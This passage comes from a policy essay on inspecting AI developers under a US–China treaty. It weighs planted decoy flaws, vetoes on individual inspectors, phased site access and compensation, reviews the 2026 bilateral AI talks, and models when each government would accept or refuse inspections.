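A repair can also reveal the flaw it fixes, since AI can help attackers work backwards from the fix, as in the Firefox tests described earlier. The host should therefore repair all its sites that share the flaw before the report leaves any of them.

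The inspecting state would object to waiting two months to learn about a violation, because a dishonest host could use that time to delete an undeclared copy of the weights. One compromise would let the inspection team immediately send a single agreed sentence saying that it suspected a deliberate breach, but hold back the details until the repair period ended.

### Planting flaws to test the inspectors

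The host could plant flaws to test whether inspectors report honestly. Airports test their screeners similarly by projecting fake images of weapons onto X-ray screens. At an AI developer, the host might create an account that has too many permissions but leads only to worthless files. If the inspectors don't report it, they either missed it or kept it to themselves.

The host needs many planted flaws to tell these two explanations apart. Suppose an honest team would find and report 80% of them, and the host wants a 90% chance of catching a dishonest team with at most about a 5% chance of wrongly accusing an honest one.

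| Share of findings the team conceals | Planted flaws the host needs |
|---|---|
| Half | About a dozen |
| A quarter | About 40 |
| A tenth | About 240 |

Planting a dozen flaws over several visits seems practical, but planting 240 doesn't. A clever team would conceal only its most valuable finding and report everything else, so counting the planted flaws that inspectors report would catch only those who conceal many.

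Planted flaws may be more useful as bait. If the host shows a flaw only to the team that visits in March, and somebody later tries to use it, the host has strong evidence that the visit led to the attack. That would help with the hardest part of enforcing a promise. In the earlier bargaining example, the stronger state would lose 2.2 if the other side caught it stealing and ended the deal. With a 10% chance of being caught, its expected loss was about 0.2. If half of its unreported findings were bait, the expected loss from using one would rise to about 1.

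The strongest intelligence service would also be the best at recognising bait. It might check a suspicious account against other intelligence, or wait a year before using it. But having to check would slow it down, which provides some protection.

Inspecting states would complain that planted flaws were entrapment, and honest inspectors would worry about their careers if they missed one. Developers might fear that a planted flaw would turn out to give real access to their systems. A host could also abuse the method by claiming that every embarrassing flaw was a plant. To prevent this, it could give the other side a digital fingerprint before the visit, computed from the full list of plants and a secret random number, and reveal the list afterwards. A host could also hide its plants so well that no honest team would find them, so it should have to show that independent testers found most of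 them under the same conditions.

### Fewer visits or shallower ones

The Open Skies Treaty gave rivals equal flight quotas, but Russia probably gained more from each flight. An AI security treaty could instead allow fewer inspection visits to the state with the stronger intelligence service. The best argument for this is that a state with good spies needs less help from inspections to check compliance.

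Suppose the stronger service would detect 40% of violations without any inspections and the weaker one 10%, and each visit catches 20% of the violations that would otherwise go unnoticed. One visit brings the stronger side's chance of detection to 52%, and three visits bring the weaker side's to 54%. The two states would then be about equally confident in each other's compliance, although the weaker one made three times as many visits.

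A government that accepted fewer visits than its rival would have to defend that at home, where legislators would probably call it a surrender. The parties would also need to agree on whose intelligence service was stronger, which the public evidence doesn't settle for the United States and China. Each government would have a reason to understate its abilities, because the weaker side would get more access.

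Fewer visits would also do little to protect the names of people who can copy the weights, since one visit may reveal them all. Shallower visits would protect the names better, because the host could withhold them every time.

A rule for shallower visits could let each state choose what to hide, such as any five kinds of detail. The United States would probably mask the names of staff with access to model weights, and China might mask the serial numbers of its chips. This would address what each side fears most without requiring either to say which was stronger. A state could abuse the rule by masking something that inspectors need, so the treaty would have to list in advance the details that neither state may hide.

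### Who may inspect

The host could also be allowed to veto individual inspectors. Suppose the other side proposes 40 names, five of them intelligence officers, and will pick a team of six at random from those the host accepts. Without a veto, the team has a 58% chance of including at least one officer. If the host strikes out ten names at random, the chance remains 58%. If it identifies three of the officers and strikes them out with seven random names, the chance falls to 30%.

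A veto over the other side's inspectors is most useful to the side that is better at spotting foreign spies. That may well be China, which has had success against the CIA's networks. The rival could also learn from each veto which of its officers the host had identified.

A host could use its veto to exclude competent inspectors rather than spies. In September 2023, Iran barred several of the International Atomic Energy Agency's most experienced inspectors, and the agency complained that this seriously affected its work. Few people can judge whether a site would stop a leading state intelligence service, so vetoing ten of them could ruin an inspection. A small annual limit on vetoes would reduce the damage.

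The treaty could also ban inspectors from intelligence work for perhaps five years after an inspection. This might stop someone from inspecting a laboratory and then spending years helping to plan an operation against it. But it wouldn't stop an inspector from talking at length to an intelligence officer on the day he got home. Intelligence services keep their staff lists secret, so the other side could hardly check who had joined. Chinese law also requires citizens to support state intelligence work when asked, so Beijing could get an inspector's help without hiring him. Washington could presumably persuade many of its inspectors to talk without such a law.

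Inspectors and the agencies that train them would object to the ban, because many of the best security experts come from intelligence services and may want to return. A state could also abuse the ban by accusing a rival's most capable former inspectors of breaking it. The ban might still be worth having if its drawbacks were small, but a host shouldn't treat it as a reason to accept deeper inspections.

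A third-party inspectorate would employ its own staff and tell each government only whether the other had complied. In principle, this would remove the trade-off between transparency and security. Coe and Vaynman point out that such an arrangement works only if both sides trust the inspectorate. A state may fear that the inspectors will hide evidence of cheating, or that its rival has penetrated them. In Iraq, the CIA penetrated United Nations inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. An inspectorate for AI developers would hold both countries' secrets in one place, and the country with the stronger intelligence service would have the better chance of obtaining them.

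### Starting with sites that matter little

The two sides could begin with data centres that run old or openly published models, where a thief would gain little. They could try out the duty to disclose, the repair period and the planted flaws there before anyone visited a site that held secret weights.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran drew a similar line between less and more sensitive sites. Coe and Vaynman note that it provided for thorough monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but none of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a weapon. Inspectors at those bases might have gathered targeting information for a future attack. Critics complained about the gap, but Coe and Vaynman argue that Iran might have rejected perfect transparency as too dangerous, and that imperfect transparency may be enough.

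Good behaviour at low-value sites would be weak evidence of good behaviour at valuable ones. If the first ten sites were each worth 1 to an intelligence service and the eleventh was worth 100, a patient service would follow the rules at the first ten to reach the eleventh. Low-value sites may also use the same software, suppliers and guard company as the important ones, so a service could use them to prepare an operation against the important sites. The host should probably begin with sites that share as little as possible with its best laboratories.

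People who want strict verification would object that violations are most likely at the sites at the end of the list. A host could also abuse the sequence by finding a new reason each year to delay the next stage. Fixed dates would prevent this, but they would force a host to open its important sites even if the early visits had gone badly. It would be safer to let either side stop at any stage and to increase the treaty's benefits with each completed stage.

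### Compensation elsewhere in the agreement

The state whose developers are more exposed could ask for something in return, such as trade concessions or access to technology. According to bargaining theory, it can get only so much before its rival would do better by breaking the deal. In the earlier example, the state with more to gain from exploitation had to receive 60% to 65% of the benefits to keep complying, so the exposed state could ask for at most five percentage points more. The exposed state's public could see the rival's larger share as a reward for not stealing.

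Some forms of compensation would also make the problem worse. If China were the more exposed state, it might ask the United States to relax its controls on AI chips. But more chips would let China run a stolen model more widely and so gain more from a theft. China might not value looser controls much, either. Lohn testified in April 2026 that the United States had loosened its chip controls in late 2025 and that China had not yet bought any of the newly permitted chips.

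Paying in instalments would be safer than making a single payment at the start, because a state could withhold the next instalment if it discovered a theft. It could also invent a theft to avoid paying, so the treaty would need an agreed standard of evidence. Meeting that standard would again involve the difficulty of proving who stole something.

### Strengthening the weaker side's defences

The parties could make the weaker side's developers harder to steal from, rather than limit the stronger service. During the Cold War, the United States shared technology with the Soviet Union for permissive action links, locks that stop anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code. It wanted to reduce the risk of an accidental or unauthorised launch, according to RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025). Years of contact between experts had made this possible,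 and the lack of such contact later hindered similar cooperation with China and Pakistan.

The United States has a comparable interest in the security of Chinese developers. If a Chinese company had a secret model that could help someone attack power stations, Washington would not want a criminal group to steal it. But while a lock on a Soviet warhead probably did little to hinder American intelligence, a better-guarded Chinese laboratory would also be harder for the NSA to enter, so the stronger intelligence service would be helping to restrict its own access.

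The main objection is that help with safety can also transfer capability. RAND gives the example of a test that measures how well an AI model can hack, which a developer could also use to train the model to hack better. Research into the inner workings of models has occasionally led to more efficient designs, which would be especially useful to Chinese companies with few advanced chips. Chinese researchers would probably discover much of this themselves, but RAND argues that even a few months' lead could matter if AI progress speeds up.

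Security measures vary in how much they would give away. Advice on screening staff or controlling entrances would do little to improve a developer's models. An AI tool that searches a network for weak passwords could help protect the developer, but the developer's government could use the same tool against American companies. The highest levels of security may require better hardware, and a chip that protects weights well might also be faster than American export controls allow.

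Better protection can encourage a state to take more risks. American officials worried that if they gave Pakistan nuclear locks, it would feel safe enough to keep its weapons at higher readiness. A developer with excellent security might likewise decide to build a more dangerous model. RAND recommends starting with less technical subjects, such as how to manage risks and report incidents. It thinks the United States could learn from China in return, because all three of China's existing AI regulations require some form of incident reporting.

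The recipient would also have to trust the help. In 2013, leaked documents suggested that the NSA had weakened a random-number generator recommended by an international standard. Beijing would have good reason to suspect any security software from Washington. The two sides could avoid much of this problem by using published designs that outside experts had examined and letting each country build its own equipment. The draft standard for RAND's highest security level is already public, so Chinese developers can use it without a treaty.

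American and Chinese nuclear laboratories tried something similar in the 1990s, when they worked together on guarding nuclear material and verifying disarmament. They shared procedures and general techniques rather than weapon designs. The exchanges ended in 1999, around the time a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs. A programme to help guard AI developers could also collapse over a theft, even one that had nothing to do with the help.

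## Would Washington and Beijing accept such inspections?

Neither government looks likely to accept inspections of its AI developers soon. By early December 2026, the two had agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. Press accounts of these agreements mention neither inspections nor how well developers guard their models. Both governments have good reasons to refuse inspections, but if they do, both will keep spying without an agreement. Even a state that fears its rival's spies should sometimes prefer inspections to that.

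### What the two governments have agreed

The AI dialogue promised in May made little progress until September, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent said beforehand that he expected the talks to cover open-weight and closed-weight models, according to 凤凰网's *美财长：美方愿与中方讨论人工智能“共同风险* (2026), a Chinese account of an Axios report. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first dialogue on AI and placed it under the two countries' trade consultations. Economic officials therefore lead the talks, but an inspection clause would also need the intelligence agencies' consent.

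Later that month, at the White House, Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for reporting serious AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the dialogue was to meet by November. Beijing called it an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

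Bessent described the agenda in a speech on 10 November, reported in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of the technology. They could do this without entering each other's laboratories. The incident channel comes closer to developer security, because the theft of a powerful model would presumably count as a serious incident. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements do not cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

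Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. This was the most specific AI commitment to come out of the meeting, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that it appears in no written statement from the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

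Both sides then confirmed another round of AI talks for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese news report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from 聯合新聞網. Neither government seems to have published an account of that round. Trump and Xi were due to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026).

### American objections and American curiosity

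David Sacks, one of Trump's top AI advisers, stated the American objection in September, saying "we don't have trust and we can't verify." Associated Press reports that he was contrasting commitments on AI with the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. The objection is serious because an American satellite could photograph a missile silo but can't see a developer copying a model onto another set of machines, and one hidden copy is enough to break a rule about where models may run. If American inspectors would miss that copy while Chinese inspectors walked through American laboratories, the United States would give away secrets and get very little assurance in return.

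Sacks is probably right about the most demanding kind of treaty, which requires model weights to be safe even from the host government. His argument is weaker for a treaty that protects weights only from outsiders, because Beijing would have less reason to break it. Verification can also deter cheating without being perfect. In the earlier bargaining example, a state did so by detecting about a fifth of failed attempts.

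Trump has objected more broadly, saying in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, according to VOA. A treaty between two countries might not count as globalist, but foreign inspectors in American server rooms would be hard to reconcile with the rest of his statement.

Some former officials want more contact with China because of what the United States would learn from it. Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the American embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, told an audience in San Francisco in July that talks show Washington where China is going with AI and where it has failed. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports her saying that a country that shut itself out would lose the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit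 it". Chu was defending diplomatic talks, but her argument applies even better to inspections, since inspectors see more than diplomats do.

She no longer speaks for the government, but her remark helps anyone in Beijing who opposes letting Americans in. They can point out that a former export control official publicly treated the chance to exploit Chinese weaknesses as a reason for contact.

### What Beijing wants and what it suspects

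Chinese officials have spoken warmly about dialogue but have not publicly invited inspectors. Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, told a defence conference in Beijing in September that there was "a growing need" for cooperation on AI. In Shenzhen, Xi called for more coordination to guard against AI's safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

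China's reasons for distrust are mostly US actions between meetings. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. An American inspector who recorded which chips a Chinese data centre used would be giving evidence to the department that writes those rules.

A Chinese strategist could believe that the United States does not want to cripple China and still expect it to use inspection findings to keep the regional balance of power in its favour. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, said in December that the United States was not "pursuing the strangulation of China" and wanted strategic stability, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). He also said that Washington insisted on a favourable balance of power in the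 region.

Beijing also doubts whether American rules bind American companies. Before the September summit, a social media account linked to Chinese state media said substantive talks could begin only after the United States showed that its safety rules worked on its own developers. This is a demand for proof, much like the one Sacks makes of China, though it may also have been partly a way to put off the talks.

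The Chinese scholar Dong argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University's security studies centre, that modern cryptography can prove to an outside party that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. Dong also wants tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did. The proposal concerns the safety of AI models in general and would not show whether a building is secure, but an American negotiator would find it easier to work with than a demand for trust.

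### What developers and researchers ask for

In July 2026 over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research, in which AI systems develop better AI, through international coordination. The verification company Amodo describes this as a request for tools that would let the United States and China slow down without naively trusting each other. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends using the dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

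The developers' best argument is that any of them that slowed down alone would fall behind. If each could check that its rivals had also slowed down, doing so would be less risky. Verification might also help with security, because a company that spends heavily on protection falls behind one that doesn't. But the signatories asked for tools and coordination, and they may not want a Chinese delegation inspecting their own offices.

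Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, supports continued restrictions on China's chip purchases. He argued in a September essay that the United States should slow China's progress, but also that pacing AI globally would require China's cooperation. China's foreign ministry responded by complaining about "fearmongering" and "vicious competition". A country may want both a lead and a treaty, but calling for both at once is an awkward way to open a negotiation about access to Chinese laboratories.

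Researchers from both sides have come closer to a common position. Shih and colleagues, a group of twelve that includes Chinese and Western scholars, argue that verification could widen the scope for cooperation between the two countries. They discuss oversight, technical proofs and checks built into infrastructure as complementary approaches, along with joint research that both sides could trust. They are cautious about how soon any of this could work, because some mechanisms are more mature than others and finding arrangements acceptable to both sides will take more research, testing and contact with governments and industry. The paper appeared five days after the Shenzhen meeting, so it could inform later rounds, but it does not bind either government.

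A more modest option is closer to what the governments already do. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that they share limited information about emerging threats and ways to detect dangerous capabilities, through the official dialogue and, for less sensitive subjects, through unofficial ones. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins, told Associated Press that a formal agreement might be nearly impossible, but that Trump and Xi could create political space just by acknowledging that AI is risky for both countries. Such steps would probably make inspections easier to discuss later, but neither government would learn from them whether the other's models were well guarded.

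If the two countries did agree on limits, they might leave out security, much as the 1963 test ban left out underground explosions. According to War on the Rocks, monitoring computing is the most straightforward limit for AI.

### Inspection compared with more spying

A government that refuses inspectors still faces foreign spies, so to judge what it gains by refusing, it has to compare a treaty with the theft it would suffer without one. The table reuses the invented figures from the earlier discussion, in which a very strong intelligence service spies on a target that improves its defences.

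| Situation | Rival's chance of stealing the model |
|---|---|
| No treaty, defences stay as they are | 80% |
| No treaty, developer improves its defences anyway | 20% |
| Treaty, improved defences, inspectors admitted | 50% |

Signing lowers the risk of theft by 30 percentage points if the developer would improve its defences only because a treaty required it, but raises the risk by 30 points if the developer would have improved them anyway. A government could in principle reach the safest row on its own by ordering its companies to improve their defences. The treaty lowers the risk only if the government can't or won't do this, which is quite possible if it doesn't want to slow its developers down.

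Now take the worse case, in which signing adds 30 points. The state may still do well to accept, because the treaty also makes its rival's models harder for third parties to steal. It should accept, leaving other benefits aside, if

**fall in the chance that a third party steals the rival's model × harm from that theft > rise in the chance that the rival steals its own model × loss from that theft**

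Suppose losing its own model would do the state 100 units of harm, so the added exposure does it 30 units of expected harm. Suppose also that a criminal group with the rival's model could do it 300 units of harm by attacking its banks and hospitals. The treaty is worth signing if it cuts the chance of such a theft by more than 10 percentage points. A cut from 15% to 3% would be enough, because it prevents 36 units of expected harm, but a cut from 15% to 8% would prevent only 21.

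Only a cut caused by the agreement counts. If the rival would have guarded its models just as well without inspectors, the left-hand side is close to zero. Knowing that the models are well guarded could still be worth something if it kept a frightened government from drastic action, such as sabotaging the laboratory that worried it.

The state with the weaker intelligence service has more to fear from inspections, but it would also learn more from them about its rival's security, because the rival can already get more of this knowledge by spying. Inspectors can also tell the host about a weakness, which spies usually can't do. A spy who discovers that criminals could easily rob a foreign laboratory can hardly warn the laboratory without revealing how he knows.

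### Why a leader and a follower may answer differently

Suppose, as an invented example, that one state has clearly better models than the other. Inspections make each state's best model 15 percentage points more likely to be stolen by the other state and 10 points less likely to be stolen by a third party.

| | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the rival steals its best model | 100 | 40 |
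| Cost of the added exposure | 15 | 6 |
| Harm if a third party steals the rival's best model | 50 | 200 |
| Benefit of better protection | 5 | 20 |
| Overall | −10 | +14 |

The leader refuses because it has more to lose and relatively little to fear from the follower's weaker models. The follower, which has less to lose and faces stronger models, accepts. Since the follower gains more than the leader loses, it could in principle pay the leader between 10 and 14 to sign.

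The United States would gain even less than this from protecting the many Chinese models that anyone can download. Washington would benefit only if Chinese developers kept their most dangerous models secret, which may be one reason Bessent wanted to discuss open-weight models. China's benefit could also be short-lived. If Chinese developers publish models about as capable as the American ones half a year later, guarding the American weights only delays criminals' access to that capability.

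The answers change if inspectors can also collect evidence for sanctions. Suppose that evidence about restricted chips harms the follower by 15 and benefits the leader by 15. The leader now comes out 5 ahead and the follower 1 behind, so the leader would accept inspections and the follower would refuse, the reverse of before. Whether inspectors may read serial numbers could therefore determine which government refuses.

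A follower may also prefer the leader's laboratories to stay badly guarded, because theft lets it catch up with fewer resources. The treaty's main requirement would work against that interest. The follower might agree to talks about security and then object to every standard high enough to stop its own hackers.

### How a rival reads a refusal

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and sent inspectors to check. Iraq secretly destroyed most of its banned weapons that year but kept obstructing the inspectors, especially at palaces and at sites belonging to the security services.

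*Verification for International AI Governance* describes Saddam Hussein's fear that inspections would help foreign powers attack his regime. The fear had some basis. After the inspectors left in December 1998, American and British aircraft bombed Iraq for four days, and their targets included forces that protected Saddam. After his capture, he told an FBI interrogator that inspectors would have shown Iran where it could do Iraq the most damage, and that this had worried him more than how the United States would react if he kept them out.

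Washington took Iraq's obstruction of weapons inspectors as proof of hidden weapons. It had some reason for suspicion, since Iraq had concealed a biological weapons programme until 1995. Inspectors returned in November 2002 with much better access and found no stockpiles, but years of obstruction had made American officials doubt that Iraq would ever show inspectors everything. The United States invaded in March 2003, and its search teams found no stockpiles either.

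A government can read too much into another state's refusal to be inspected. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 30% chance that a state is hiding a violation. A violator would refuse inspections 90% of the time, and an innocent state that fears that inspectors will exploit what they find would refuse 60% of the time. A refusal should then raise the estimated chance of a violation from 30% to 39%. A government that ignores this fear, and thinks an innocent state would refuse only 5% of the time, would raise its estimate to 89%.

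The United States and China could misread each other in the same way. If China kept inspectors out of a data centre because they could easily recruit its staff as spies, Washington might conclude that the centre was full of smuggled chips. If an American laboratory refused a visit to protect its model weights, Beijing might suspect a secret weapons project. Such suspicions would more probably lead to tighter chip controls or a faster AI race than to an invasion, since both countries have nuclear weapons. If both countries refused all inspections from the start, neither would learn much from the other's refusal.

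A state can make a refusal easier to interpret by being specific. For example, it could withhold the names of its staff but offer a device that confirms how many people can copy the weights. This helps only if the offer covers something a violator would want to hide, because otherwise a violator could make the same offer. An early offer also helps. Iraq opened up to inspectors when war was already close, too late to change Washington's mind.

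### Who could block inspections at home

An American president needs the votes of two thirds of the senators present to ratify a treaty. In 1999 the Senate rejected a treaty banning all nuclear tests, with 48 votes for and 51 against. A president could try an agreement that doesn't need this vote, but Congress can still refuse to fund it. Since 2011 Congress has barred NASA from using its funds for most direct cooperation with China unless the agency meets special conditions.

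The politics were difficult in late 2026. The Shenzhen meeting followed Republican losses in the midterm elections and coincided with a scandal at Nvidia involving an alleged Chinese spy, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Support in Congress for strict limits on AI would not necessarily extend to letting Chinese officials inspect American companies. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, is among the members who want such limits and has called for an urgent pause in advanced development.

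Congress can also approve inspections but weaken them. When the United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, the law that put it into effect provided for search warrants if a company didn't consent to an inspection. It also let the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. If Congress attached that exception to an AI agreement, Beijing would presumably claim one too, and each government could then keep inspectors out of the laboratories its rival most wanted to see.

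Security agencies have blocked or slowed much smaller proposals. Beijing revealed after Xi's September visit that the two countries' militaries have been working on a memorandum about preventing accidents. The Korea Times reports that progress has been slow because officials in the American administration disagree. If that memorandum is so hard to finish, a clause that lets Chinese inspectors examine the defences of an American AI laboratory will be much harder to agree on. Asia Society warns that even the AI safety dialogue is vulnerable to concerns about intent, access, verification and security.

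American developers own the buildings that would be inspected, so they could demand a warrant, go to court or lobby against the treaty. They could also agree and then move their most sensitive work to a site the treaty didn't cover. The government has some leverage as a large customer, but it would need the companies' engineers to make any inspection useful, and a company that cooperated grudgingly could leave the inspectors with little to report.

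In China, the main obstacle would probably be the security services, since neither the legislature nor a private company is likely to defy Xi openly. *local detours on a narrow path*, a forum post about how AI treaties might fail, warns that enforcement could also be a problem because Chinese regulators can lack the power or independence to uphold national law, let alone a treaty. It also offers an encouraging precedent, since the International Atomic Energy Agency already inspects civil nuclear sites in China. Admitting an American team to a leading AI developer would be a much bigger step, though, because the agency's inspectors work for an international body and visit facilities that China volunteered.

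Inspectors in China would also need legal protection. Sky News Arabia reported that, shortly before the Miami summit, three American agencies warned companies that new Chinese regulations could create risks for firms that check their supply chains and could stop some managers and employees from leaving the country. China replied that the rules did not target any particular country. But an American inspector would have to question a Chinese developer about its hardware suppliers, and few would want to do so without a written guarantee that they could leave China afterwards.
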